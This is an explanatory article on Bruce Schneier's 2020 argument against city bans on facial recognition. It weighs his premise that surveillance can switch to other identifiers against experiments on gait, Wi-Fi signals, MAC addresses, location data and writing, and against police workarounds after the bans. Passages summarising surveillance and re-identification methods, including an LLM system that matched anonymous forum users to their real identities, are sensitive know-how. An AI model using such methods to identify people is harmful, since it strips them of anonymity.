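# Bruce Schneier's 2020 argument against facial recognition bans

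## What Schneier argued and which bans he was answering

In *We're Banning Facial Recognition. We're Missing the Point*, an opinion essay published in The New York Times on January 20, 2020, the American security writer Bruce Schneier argued against bans on facial recognition. Since May 2019, a handful of American cities had barred their own governments from using the technology, and activists were calling for a nationwide ban. Schneier, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, called these efforts well intentioned but "the wrong way to fight against modern surveillance." In his view, the purpose of surveillance is to treat people differently, and facial recognition is only one of many ways to identify them.

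Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images to establish or confirm who someone is. Confirming is simpler, as when a phone checks that the face in front of it is its owner's before unlocking. Establishing an identity means comparing one face with many, which police in San Diego County did with phones and tablets. An officer took someone's picture, and the software used the distance between the eyes as a baseline, examined the textures and patterns of the face, and compared the result with 1.8 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Police and ICE facial biometrics system in San Diego shut down*. The software measures how alike two faces are, so someone has to decide how alike they must be to count as a match. Olivia Shen shows how important that choice is in *Getting the Balance Right with Facial Recognition*, a commentary for the Washington think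 tank CSIS. The American Civil Liberties Union ran 120 pictures of California lawmakers through Amazon's software at its default confidence setting of 80 percent and got 26 false matches. Amazon recommends 99 percent for police work.

### The measures he named

- **San Francisco** was the first US city to act. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, reported the Board of Supervisors’ vote of May 14, 2019. The final vote, on an amended text, came on June 4.
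- **Somerville**, Massachusetts, followed on June 27 with the first ban on the East Coast, which also applied only to government, as WBUR’s *Somerville Bans Government Use Of Facial Recognition Tech* (2019) records.
- **Oakland**’s council voted unanimously on July 16. According to ABC7 News’ *Oakland bans city use of facial recognition tech* (2019), the police could neither acquire the software nor rely on another agency’s use of it.
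- **Brookline**, Massachusetts, passed its ban on December 11. The digital-rights group EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, counted it as the fifth municipality to do so. The fourth was Berkeley, California, which Schneier’s list leaves out.
- **California** passed a narrower law for the whole state, and San Diego suspended its program because of it.

The San Diego program was the only one on the list that Schneier described as already running. EFF reported that more than 30 agencies shared 1,309 devices and that officers made over 65,500 scans with them between 2016 and 2018. The California Legislature's *AB 1215* (2019) barred police from using facial recognition "or other biometric surveillance" on cameras that officers wore or carried, or on the footage from them. Biometric surveillance relies on measurable features of the body or its behavior, such as a face, an iris or a way of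 walking. The law covered San Diego's phones and tablets, which were cameras that officers carried, and on December 23, 2019, the San Diego Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition Devices* (2019) ordered members to stop using the application from January 1, 2020. Detectives could still search a still from a shop's security camera under the law, which expired on January 1, 2023.

### The argument

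Schneier breaks surveillance into three steps. Identification is singling out the same person consistently over time, with or without a name. Correlation is joining data about that person from different times and sources. Discrimination is treating people differently on the basis of the joined data, whether or not the law forbids it, so that a different advertisement counts as well as a worse credit card offer. Set out as premises and a conclusion, his case runs like this:

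1. Companies and governments watch people in order to treat them differently, and they get there by identifying people and correlating data about them.
2. A face is one identifier among many. Others are a heartbeat, a gait, fingerprints and iris patterns that a camera can read from meters away, phone numbers, credit card numbers, license plates, and the MAC address, a number that a phone broadcasts on wireless networks.
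3. None of this needs a name. A cookie can follow an anonymous person around the internet, and a store can follow an anonymous face.
4. An organization that loses one identifier can therefore switch to another and carry on.
5. So society needs rules for all three steps: when anyone may identify people without their knowledge or consent, how companies may combine and trade the data, and when they may treat people differently because of it.

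A city ban on facial recognition is a technology-specific rule because it names the technology it restricts. Schneier called for technology-neutral rules, which restrict a use or an effect regardless of the technology that produces it.

Suppose a woman walks into a department store that uses facial recognition. A camera over the door takes her picture, and the software finds no match in the store's files, so it opens a new record under a number. When she comes back a week later, the software matches her face to that record. The store has now identified her in Schneier's sense, although nobody there knows who she is. It adds the aisles she walked through and the ten minutes she spent among the winter coats. When she pays by credit card, her name goes on the record, and the store can buy more information about her from a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people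 it doesn't deal with directly. The broker may know her income, her profession and what she reads. Schneier calls this linking of data "correlation." On her third visit, the store discriminates between shoppers, in Schneier's sense, by showing her expensive coats on a screen near the entrance and giving the man behind her a discount code.

The store could also track her without a camera. A receiver in the ceiling would pick up the MAC address of her phone, and the store would open a record under that number instead. When she returned with the phone, the receiver would log the same number, and her card payment would attach her name exactly as before. Only the first line of the record would differ. She could, however, avoid this kind of tracking by leaving her phone at home, and she has no such option with her face.

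Schneier's argument depends most on surveillance systems switching from one identifier to another, and he was careful to state this conditionally. He wrote that a ban "won't make any difference if" the systems switch to MAC addresses in response. He gave no example of an organization that had done so, though San Francisco's ban had been in force for only about six months. His list also mixes identifiers that businesses already used every day, such as card numbers, with others that were much less established. For gait, he linked to the website of Watrix, a gait recognition company. He conceded that nobody had a comprehensive database of heartbeats or gaits, but argued that this made the technologies no less effective, because they only need to identify people consistently over time.

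That reply works for the department store, which only needs to recognize a returning customer. It works less well for a police officer who has a picture of a stranger and wants a name. A gait is of little use without a file of known gaits to search, whereas San Diego's officers had 1.8 million mugshots to compare faces against.

### Whom the bans bound

The difference matters because the op-ed was mostly about corporations, which the city bans did not cover. Schneier wrote that in countries like the United States corporations build the surveillance infrastructure to influence what people buy, and that the government uses it “incidentally.” His examples are advertisements, credit card offers, smart billboards, Google and Facebook. MIT Technology Review’s *Why San Francisco’s ban on face recognition is only the start* had pointed out in 2019 that private companies in the city could go on using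 the technology. The department store in the example could have run its cameras in San Francisco just as freely after the ban. Among the measures Schneier mentioned, only a pledge by forty music festivals not to use facial recognition concerned private business.

The cities also had other harms in mind. The preamble to the Somerville City Council's *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville* (2019) compares face surveillance in public places to making everyone carry and display photo identification at all times. It also lists false matches, which are more common for women, young people and people of color, and the chilling of free speech. Governments do these things to residents, so a rule that binds only the government is a sensible remedy. Somerville's ordinance binds the city and anyone acting on its behalf, covers both face surveillance systems and information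 from them, and bars evidence obtained in breach of it from city proceedings. It names no other technology and would not have stopped Somerville's police from tracking people by their phones, so Schneier's description of a ban fixed on one identification method fits it well.

Schneier's criticism fits San Francisco badly. In the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019), the ban on face recognition is one subsection of a long chapter on surveillance technology in general. The chapter covers any device or software designed to collect information that someone could associate with an individual. Its examples include license plate readers, toll readers, software that recognizes voices, irises and gaits, and cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone mast to collect the identifying numbers of nearby phones. Several of these are substitutes Schneier had in mind. The list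 doesn't include receivers for MAC addresses, but the general definition seems wide enough to cover them.

Before a city department could acquire such a tool, or put an old one to a new use, it had to go through a fixed procedure:

- The department wrote an impact report on the tool’s purpose, its cost and its likely effect on civil liberties.
- A city technology committee drew up a policy for the tool and considered it at a public hearing.
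- The Board of Supervisors voted on the policy as an ordinance.

The policy had to state how long the department would keep the data and which agencies could receive it, which are rules that bear on correlation. The Board also declared that it would approve a policy only if the benefits outweighed the costs and the uses would not have a disparate impact on any community, which is a rule about discrimination. San Francisco had therefore already adopted something close to Schneier's three-part regulation for its own departments. Oakland and Berkeley had also put their bans inside wider surveillance laws, but the op-ed does not mention any of these broader rules.

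His objection keeps some force even in San Francisco. Requiring the Board's approval is weaker than a ban, because the Board can vote yes. The District Attorney and the Sheriff could exempt investigative work by certifying that they needed to. Departments could also still receive data that a private company had gathered without face recognition, as long as there was no agreement for a regular supply. Schneier was worried about this kind of government use of corporate data. The wider rules have also proved easier to loosen than the ban on face recognition, which remains in place. Since Proposition E, a ballot measure of March 2024, the San Francisco Administrative Code has let the police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval.

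San Francisco had run into a different problem with technology-specific rules. Its ban defined facial recognition to include confirming who someone is as well as identifying them, which made city-issued iPhones illegal because they unlock by recognizing their owner's face. In December 2019 the supervisors amended the ban so that staff could keep the phones and type a passcode instead, as Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019) reported. The amendment took effect on January 20, 2020, the day the op-ed appeared.

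### The reception and the postscript

The essay came out just after a Times investigation of Clearview AI, a company that had copied billions of photographs from social networks so that police could search them by face. One of Clearview's investors had told the paper that "you can't ban technology." The New York Times column *We Need a Law to Save Us From Dystopia* (2020), published the day after Schneier's essay, rejected that view and used his three steps to call for a comprehensive federal privacy law. It compared Clearview's app to an engine and the photographs on social networks to its fuel, and called for a law that dealt with both. As a warning about broad laws, the column noted that companies subject to Europe's data protection rules had avoided giving people their own location data by declaring it "anonymous," although anyone could easily tie it to an advertising identifier. A technology-neutral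 law would have a similar gap if it protected only named people, because it would miss the nameless tracking that Schneier described.

In the column's summary, Schneier suggested that banning facial recognition "isn't enough," which is milder than "the wrong way to fight." The civil liberties group Statewatch took a similar message from the essay, that privacy advocates needed to broaden their focus. Schneier objected that the bans restricted too little. Shen's commentary for CSIS, also from 2020, opposed wholesale bans for nearly the opposite reason. Shen thought that banning the technology meant blaming it for human error and poor policy, and wanted safeguards under which police and businesses could keep using it.

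Schneier himself moved toward the milder reading a week after publication, when he reposted the essay on his blog on January 27 as *Modern Mass Surveillance* and added a postscript. On rereading, he found the essay “overly critical” of activists and explained that he had been thinking about technology, not political tactics. He now wrote that focusing on face recognition in the short term made sense because the issue is easy to explain, “viscerally creepy, and obviously actionable,” and because police use of it raises clear constitutional questions. He also argued that small wins build momentum for further wins. “I should have been kinder to those in the trenches,” he wrote, and he urged readers to sign a petition for a moratorium.

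The postscript withdraws the tactical criticism, because campaigners can't be right to begin with bans if bans are the wrong way to fight. Schneier took back nothing he had said about the three steps, the many identifiers or the need for rules on each step. Together, the two texts support dealing with faces first and the rest of the system later. The claim about momentum was new, and he offered little support for it beyond the wins themselves.

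Schneier had already supported a moratorium in October 2019, three months before the op-ed, when he told his blog's readers that he had signed the same petition and that they should too, though he did not expect countries to adopt it. *A Moratorium on Facial Recognition Technology for Mass Surveillance* (The Public Voice, 2019) calls on governments to suspend further deployment until they have legal rules in place, which is consistent with wanting better rules. Its reasoning is harder to reconcile with the op-ed, because it singles out facial recognition as the only biometric technology able to scan whole urban areas.

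In late February 2020 Schneier went further and signed an open letter from more than 150 academics. They wrote that facial recognition “should not be used at all” on university campuses, according to Common Dreams’ *More than 150 College Faculty Staff Sign Open Letter Against Facial Recognition* (2020). He returned to the technology in *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition* (2023), a short post about an unreleased, head-worn Facebook device that could name the people its wearer meets. He predicted “enormous” social implications and did not mention bans.

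Some early evidence supports the claim about momentum. In January 2021 Oakland extended its ban to voice recognition and to any technology that identifies people at a distance by their bodies or behavior, including gait, as EFF reported. That June Amnesty International (2021) and more than 170 other organizations called for a ban on using faces, gaits, voices or any other biometric identifier for mass surveillance. Both measures went beyond faces to other bodily traits, but neither covered phone signals or card payments.

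## Experiments on identifying people without their faces

Schneier's argument assumes that an organization that loses one identifier can replace it with another. Whether that is possible depends on how well the others work and how many people they can tell apart. A department store has to pick a returning customer out of perhaps tens of thousands, while police may have to search millions of records. Face searches can handle millions, so they are the standard for judging the alternatives.

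### Face searches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition software. In a one-to-many search, the software misses if the person is in the database but it fails to return the right entry. A few months before Schneier's essay, NIST (2019) reported miss rates approaching 0.1 percent among 12 million people, although at least one image in twenty gave a score so weak that a human had to judge the match. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, likewise report that the leading algorithms of 2023 return the correct entry in 99.9 percent of searches of 12 million mugshots.

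The low error rates come mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020). Software has since become better at handling worse pictures. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* covers a March 2025 round in which software compared low-quality webcam pictures with 1.6 million mugshots. The 11th-place system ranked the right person first in all but 7 of every 10,000 searches for people who were in the file. The software returned a candidate every time, so it would also have offered a match for someone who wasn't in the file. In NIST's latest round, the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) cut its errors on visa and border searches by more than 40 percent from its 2025 entry.

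Recognizing faces in surveillance footage is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in 1,000 in controlled settings, but describes accuracy as much lower, and harder to measure, when people aren't cooperating. Test conditions are fairly close to those of an officer photographing someone at arm's length, but not to those of a camera over a shop door.

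### Heartbeats and gaits

The heartbeat is the weakest of the substitutes Schneier listed. In 2019 MIT Technology Review reported on Jetson, an infrared laser developed for the Pentagon that detects the tiny movements a heartbeat causes on the surface of the body or clothing. It worked at 200 meters and was more than 95 percent accurate under good conditions, but the article did not give the number of people tested. The person had to sit or stand still for about 30 seconds, and a thick winter coat blocked the laser.

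Gait recognition by camera is further along. The software reduces a video of someone walking to a series of outlines or joint positions and compares their shape and rhythm with stored examples. For *Gait Recognition in the Wild* (2021), Zhu and colleagues collected outdoor footage of about 26,000 people. A leading method had scored around 95 percent on 124 people walking normally in a laboratory, but its top match was correct less than half the time on the outdoor footage, though later methods do better.

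### Wi-Fi signals

A router can also pick up a person's gait. Since Wi-Fi 5, routers have been able to aim their signals at each device, a technique called beamforming. To do so, the router sends a test signal, and the device measures how it arrived and sends back a compressed report. A person walking through the signal's path changes the measurement in a pattern that depends on how they move. Devices send these reports without encryption, as *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) confirms, so anyone in range can record them with an ordinary Wi-Fi card and no password.

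Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, tested whether the reports reveal who is walking. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, they recorded 197 people from a student panel and got usable beamforming data for 161. Each person crossed the room 40 times at a normal pace, and then walked with a backpack, with a crate, through a turnstile and in a hurry. The researchers trained a neural network on four-fifths of the normal walks and had it identify the walker in the rest. It was right 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for guessing, and it still recognized people reliably in the other walking styles. To check that it hadn't just learned quirks of each recording session, they gave it recordings of the empty room. Even with two guesses, it picked the person who had just left or was about to enter only 2.34 percent of the time.

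This is strong evidence for Schneier's premise, because the volunteers carried no device and faced no camera. But the result depends heavily on the position of the antennas. When the researchers trained the network on one antenna position and tested it on another, accuracy mostly fell below 5 percent. It passed 25 percent only for two antennas that differed just in height. A store that trained a system to recognize a customer's walk at the entrance would have to train it again to recognize the same customer elsewhere in the store.

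The network also chose only among the 161 people it had trained on, so the experiment can't show whether it would recognize that someone was new. The department store's system has to do that before it can open a record. Each volunteer took part for an hour at most and wore no baggy clothes, skirts or heels. Identification in Schneier's sense has to last longer than an hour, and Todt and colleagues list long-term robustness as an open question.

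In *WhoFi*, Avola, Emam and colleagues (2025) matched people correctly 95.5 percent of the time using channel state information, a more detailed Wi-Fi measurement. They had only 14 people, from existing recordings of short walks in T-shirts, coats and backpacks. Reading this data requires modified firmware, and Todt and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 6 percent of Wi-Fi devices in use support it. Their own system reached 82.4 percent accuracy with channel state information on 170 people. Avola and colleagues call Wi-Fi sensing privacy-preserving, while Todt and colleagues reject that description and treat it as an attack.

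Only one of the earlier Wi-Fi studies that the Karlsruhe team reviewed tested identification on more than 50 people. NIST's largest facial recognition test includes about 75,000 times as many people as the Karlsruhe test.

### MAC addresses

Schneier's own example of an identifier that could replace faces was the MAC address, but phones were already making it less useful when he wrote. A phone searching for a network sends out short requests, which used to include its permanent MAC address. Apple began using random addresses in these requests in 2014. Android 10 in 2019 and Apple's iOS 14 in 2020 also made phones use a different random address for each network they join, by default. A ceiling receiver that only picks up signals from passing phones would now usually record a returning customer as a new one.

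This protection has sometimes failed. For *A Study of MAC Address Randomization in Mobile Devices and When it Fails* (2017), Martin and colleagues sent phones a low-level message addressed to their permanent number. Every phone they tested answered, even if it was using random numbers. A tracker must already know the permanent number to use this method, so it can confirm that a particular phone is nearby but can't be used to find out whose phones are nearby. Fenske and colleagues tested 160 phone models for *Three Years Later* (2021) and found that very new phones with current software generally protected their owners well, but many other phones still in use did not.

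Schneier's example therefore holds for old phones and for customers who join the store's Wi-Fi, but it mostly fails for people who only walk past. A phone generally shows a network the same random number whenever it rejoins, although recent iPhones change it periodically on open networks.

An observer could also combine phone and gait data. In a scenario that Todt and colleagues describe but did not test, the observer uses a phone's MAC address as a label while learning how its owner walks. If the owner later attends a protest without the phone, the observer could still recognize their walk from Wi-Fi signals. Random MAC addresses would make the label harder to obtain.

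### Movement records and writing

An organization that already holds records of where people have been may not need a new sensor to identify them. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues studied phone location data, without names, for 1.5 million people. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) restates their result that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to distinguish 95 percent of those people from everyone else in the data.

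A rough calculation shows why so few points are enough. Suppose one person in 1,000 is near a given phone mast in a given hour. The first point cuts 1.5 million candidates to 1,500. If people moved independently, the second would leave one or two. But neighbors commute together and colleagues share an office, so each point rules out fewer people than that. Farzanehfar and colleagues studied three months of records for a million people. Two points singled out 69 percent of them, three 93 percent and four 98 percent, even though the locations were accurate only to about a square kilometer.

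The privacy researcher El Emam had argued that people are harder to single out in bigger datasets, and estimated that four location points would single out only about 1 percent of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million. When Farzanehfar and colleagues applied the same method to their own data, it predicted that two points would single out 30 percent of a million people, but the actual figure was about 70 percent. They estimate that four points would single out 93 percent of people in a country of 60 million, and they prove a lower bound of 22 percent, assuming people's movements are independent of one another.

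Card payments, also on Schneier's list, can identify people in a similar way. *Unique in the shopping mall*, by de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, found that the place and time of four purchases were enough to re-identify 90 percent of 1.1 million cardholders. A unique pattern of purchases doesn't supply a name, so someone still has to learn the four points from another source, such as posts tagged with a location. Joining that source to the card data identifies the person, so Schneier's first two steps, identification and correlation, happen at once. Neither step is affected by a rule about cameras.

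Language models can now also identify some people from what they write online. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages and removed the names and links. They then gave a summary of each user's posts to a model that could search the web. The model named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and did not name nearly all the others.

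In a second test, the researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. One model summarized the clues in each account, a similarity search picked the 100 closest candidates, and other models chose among them and rated their confidence. At a confidence threshold where 99 percent of its matches were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the people. An older method that compared fixed attributes, such as employers and cities, found 0.1 percent. Users who link to their real names probably take less care than most to stay anonymous, so typical accounts should be harder to identify. When the researchers used only film reviews extracted from Reddit posts, the system matched 2.8 percent at the same threshold.

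### Why faces may be a special case

The strongest reply to Schneier appeared in October 2019, before his essay, in *What Happens When Employers Can Read Your Facial Expressions?* by the philosopher Evan Selinger and Woodrow Hartzog. To the argument that rules should cover all surveillance and not one technology, they replied that society can't wait years for such rules while facial recognition spreads, and that the law often singles out unusual technologies, such as cars and medical devices. They considered faces unusual because they are hard to hide, easy to capture and central to who people are. Driver's license photos had also put most American adults in what they called "a perpetual police lineup." They wanted the ban to cover businesses too, so Schneier's point about corporations doesn't count against their proposal.

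Barrett (2020) adds in *Ban Facial Recognition Technologies for Children—and for Everyone Else* that faces are hard or impossible to change, that covering them in public is often illegal, and that no other technology can exploit existing photo databases in the same way.

| Identifier | Can people hide it? | Can people change it? | Can others read it at a distance? | Is it on file with names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
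| Face | Rarely in daily life | Hardly | Yes, with ordinary cameras | Yes, in license, passport and mugshot files |
| Gait | Not while walking | Hard to keep up | Yes, by camera or Wi-Fi | No comparable file |
| Phone signal | Yes, by leaving the phone at home | Most phones do so automatically | Yes, within radio range | With phone companies, not with stores |
| License plate | Only by not driving | With paperwork | Yes, by camera | Yes, in vehicle registrations |

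Selinger and Hartzog compared faces with fingerprints and DNA, which they said require contact or a sample. Gait is a harder comparison for them because it does about as well as a face on every criterion except existing records that link it to a name. Their argument therefore depends mainly on those records, which matter more to police than to department stores. License plates come closest to faces, but they identify cars, so they can't be used to identify people on a sidewalk or in a shop.

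In a later article, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues for a ban on facial recognition to preserve obscurity, the protection people have when finding them takes effort. Lermen and colleagues conclude that anonymous online accounts have lost the same protection, so faces are less of an exception in this respect.

Laboratory accuracy also doesn't show how many of the people a system scans will be strangers. Suppose a gait system watches for ten shoplifters among 20,000 visitors a day and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would raise about 200 false alarms daily. A store could accept that if it were only choosing advertisements, but a police force could not sensibly stop 200 people. Facial recognition can be installed using existing cameras and photo files, while the Karlsruhe method would need labeled recordings of people walking from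 every antenna position. Identifying people by their writing needs no equipment on site, and Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile for their web searches.

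## What police did after their cities banned facial recognition

Schneier predicted that surveillance would continue after a ban by switching from faces to some other identifier. The best-documented police response has instead been outsourcing, in which police get another agency or a business to run facial recognition searches for them. Only substitution, the switch to another identifier, directly supports his prediction. A few governments have also repealed their bans, so police there no longer need either workaround.

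### Asking someone else to search

In January 2021, a year after the essay, The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 bans. Officials in six cities (Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda, Madison, Northampton and Easthampton) acknowledged that police could still get results from facial recognition. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and software run by another government body. Madison police said they could use results from businesses, while Easthampton police said they could use results from other agencies but not businesses. Northampton's police chief said police there could use results from both, but Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the city's law has no such exception and forbids spending even staff time on facial recognition.

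In 2020, San Francisco police sent other agencies a bulletin with a photo of someone suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local departments, ran the photo through face-matching software and sent back a name. The city's ban does not bind the center, and its director told The Markup that it runs a face search whenever it gets an identification request. San Francisco police said several officers had already recognized the suspect. After city officials objected, the department said it would not be able to use such identifications in future.

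MacMillan (2024), reporting for The Washington Post, found that San Francisco officers had also directly requested at least five searches from the regional center and from police in neighboring Daly City. None produced a match. A department spokesman said the requests had violated the ordinance, but the city imposed no consequences. Chesa Boudin, the former district attorney, believed that officers also circulated fliers of suspects so that other agencies would search the faces without being asked. The spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory."

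Austin's 2020 resolution barred city employees from using facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, unless the city manager approved an exception for imminent danger. Austin officers still received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb with access to Clearview AI. One officer replied to a set of photos, "That's him! Thank you very much." Austin officers had explicitly asked for at least six of the searches by email.

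None of these officers tried to identify people by their gait or phone signals instead. They broke or stretched their cities' rules to get a face search, which suggests that they had no good substitute for identifying a stranger from a picture. That counts against Schneier's argument and supports Selinger and Hartzog's point about existing photo files.

Technology-neutral rules would not have stopped the outsourcing either. If San Francisco had banned its police from identifying people by any means, the regional center could still have run the photo. The more direct remedy is a tighter ban that covers using results as well as running searches, and that punishes breaches. Austin's experience shows that wording alone isn't enough. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts had warned The Markup that police can't always tell how an outside tip came about, and that they may ignore a rule against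 using it. Crockford thought a federal restriction would work best.

Broad rules did help expose violations of San Francisco's facial recognition ban. The city's police disclosed the five requests in an annual report that they have to file on their use of any surveillance technology.

Businesses and residents can also supply police with facial recognition. In 2022, New Orleans passed an ordinance that limited police use of the technology to certain violent crimes and required oversight by trained examiners at a state facility. According to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*, officers then received live alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit with 200 facial recognition cameras on private property. When a camera recognized someone on a wanted list, an app sent officers the location. Police used the system in dozens of arrests from 2023. Shortly before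 The Washington Post exposed the practice, they said they would suspend it. Schneier was right in this case that private surveillance would also serve the government. But a ban can cover private cameras too, as Portland, Oregon, had shown in September 2020 when it included restaurants, shops and other places open to the public in its ban, over objections from banks and retailers.

These are only the cases that came to light through public records, officials' admissions or a prosecution. The true number of outsourced searches is unknown, because investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it. Officers in San Diego County ran tens of thousands of scans before 2020, far more than the number of documented outsourced searches. Unless undetected searches vastly outnumber the documented ones, the bans probably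 prevented a large number of searches.

### Switching to another identifier

The clearest example of substitution is Track, a video analysis tool from the company Veritone. An investigator describes a person by body size, gender, hair, shoes, clothing and accessories. The software finds matching people in recorded footage and assembles a timeline of their movements across cameras. The footage can come from police body cameras, drones, YouTube or residents' doorbell cameras. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors began using it in August 2024.

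Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, said the "whole vision" behind Track was how to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces." Track also works when a face is hidden or out of view. The head of Veritone's public-sector business described it more modestly, as a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of videos.

The ACLU learned of Track from the magazine's reporters and said it was the first non-biometric tracking system it had seen used at scale in the United States. Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, called it "potentially authoritarian." Track's weakness as an identifier is that people change their clothes. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU attorney, answered that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter will look the same to the software each day. In that case, Track identifies people in Schneier's sense.

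At least one company has built a product around the switch that Schneier predicted, but MIT Technology Review could not establish that any police under a ban had made the switch. Track shows why he preferred technology-neutral rules. Laws on biometric data generally cover lasting traits such as a face or gait, so clothing falls outside them and body size is a borderline case. Even Oakland's extended ban might not cover a search for a red coat. San Francisco's general definition of surveillance technology probably would, and the police would then need the Board's approval.

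Police use of license plate readers is harder to interpret. A reader photographs passing vehicles and logs each plate with a time and place, so police can look up where a car has been. San Francisco began installing Flock Safety readers in 2024, five years after banning facial recognition. By June 2026, the city had 518 readers and other cameras and shared their data with 319 California agencies, as Zhou reported in *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (2026).

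In May 2026, San Francisco police auditing the system found 299 improper searches over about a year. All came through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which had supplied the face match in 2020. Analysts from a federally funded network, who had access through the center at night, had searched the data for about three dozen federal and out-of-state agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration and the IRS. California law forbids police from sharing plate data with such agencies. The police chief said the searches involved crimes such as homicide and drug trafficking and that none mentioned immigration enforcement.

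The department said the 299 improper searches made up 0.005 percent of all searches in the period, Local News Matters reported, which implies a total of about six million. Each improper search also went to between 531 and 763 other police agencies, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. Brian Hofer, who runs the watchdog group Secure Justice, thinks the audit understated the problem. He counted more than 1.7 million searches by 3,841 agencies from outside California in 2024 and 2025. The audit went back only to May 2025, and the department maintains that no out-of-state agency ever had direct access.

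Schneier could point to the readers as a way of following people that a face ban leaves alone. That doesn't mean the bans caused them to spread, and several facts suggest otherwise:

- The ACLU published a report on plate readers in 2013, six years before the first face ban, as ACLU of San Diego and Imperial Counties notes.
- San Mateo County borders San Francisco but is not subject to its ban. Readers are "widely deployed" there too, according to San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026).
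- San Diego approved its readers in August 2023, seven months after the expiry of the state law that had ended its officers' face scans.
- Readers mostly do a different job. The San Diego Police Department (2025) credited them with helping in more than 320 arrests, over 270 of them of suspected car thieves.

The readers would probably have spread even without the bans. Confirming this would require comparing similar cities with and without bans, before and after the bans took effect. San Mateo County allows only a rough version of that comparison, since its cities may have their own limits.

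Plate data can also be used for correlation, Schneier's second step, and a ban on facial recognition does not prevent this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that San Diego police had quietly signed up for another Flock product, Nova, which has raised concerns because it uses plate data to connect people with their personal information. Flock has said it will not supply police with data taken from the dark web.

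### Repeals and further restrictions

In his postscript, Schneier defended the bans as small wins that would build momentum for larger ones, but some of the bans did not last. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) lists Virginia and New Orleans among the places that have reversed theirs. California also let its law on officers' cameras expire.

The number of bans also seems to have grown slowly after the first rush. The Markup found 17 bans to examine by January 2021, and MacMillan cites a trade group's count of 21 cities or counties, plus Vermont, in May 2024. The two totals may not count the same things, and neither shows how many bans passed each year. The 2020 protests over George Floyd's murder, along with San Francisco's example, helped cause the early rush. Many of the bans followed the protests, and Austin's was part of a resolution that also restricted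 tear gas and chokeholds.

In 2026 the momentum was in restricting other tools, above all Flock's plate readers:

- Mountain View, California, ended its Flock contract in February, after its police found that out-of-state agencies had been accessing the data.
- San Jose kept its readers in March but scaled back parts of the program, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026).
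- Cincinnati's council adopted a motion in September to draw up guidelines for plate readers, cameras and drones, as Steffen reported in *City council is looking to restrict surveillance technology in Cincinnati. Here's how* (2026).
- Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 in October to ban plate readers and certain surveillance cameras. Askins (2026), in *Bloomington council votes 7–0 to ban license plate readers*, describes a disputed amendment, which passed 5–2, that allows access to recordings for criminal investigations.
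- Pflugerville, Texas, canceled its Flock contract and then passed rules on AI, surveillance tools and the sharing of city data, according to Leh (2026), in *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*.

Urbana, Illinois, took the broadest approach. WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations* dates the vote to early August 2026. The ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval before they acquire or use a new surveillance tool, but doesn't ban the tools outright. It covers plate readers, facial recognition, GPS trackers, drones and software for getting into phones, among other tools. The city must also publish an annual report on its tools and the data they collect. The ordinance exempts some routine or legally required equipment, such as police body cameras, and lets departments use a tool for 30 days without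 approval in an emergency. IPM Newsroom's *Urbana enacts ordinance to require council approval for use of surveillance technology* reports that Shirese Hursey, the only member to vote against it, feared the delays would harm Black and lower-income residents who suffer from crime.

On November 16, 2026, San Diego's city council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw the police department's authorization to use plate readers. It then voted 5–2 to withdraw authorization for the "Smart Streetlights," the roughly 500 cameras that carried the readers. The council let the police keep dozens of other surveillance technologies, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). A later council could presumably grant the two authorizations again.

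It has happened before. The city agreed a decade ago to put cameras in streetlights to monitor traffic and parking, police began using the footage in 2018, and protests got the network shut down in 2020. Less than three years later the council approved a new one with plate readers. The TRUST SD Coalition, which formed during the first campaign, also led the second, as PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) recounts. (PANA, an immigrant support group, belongs to the coalition and was republishing a San Diego Union-Tribune article.)

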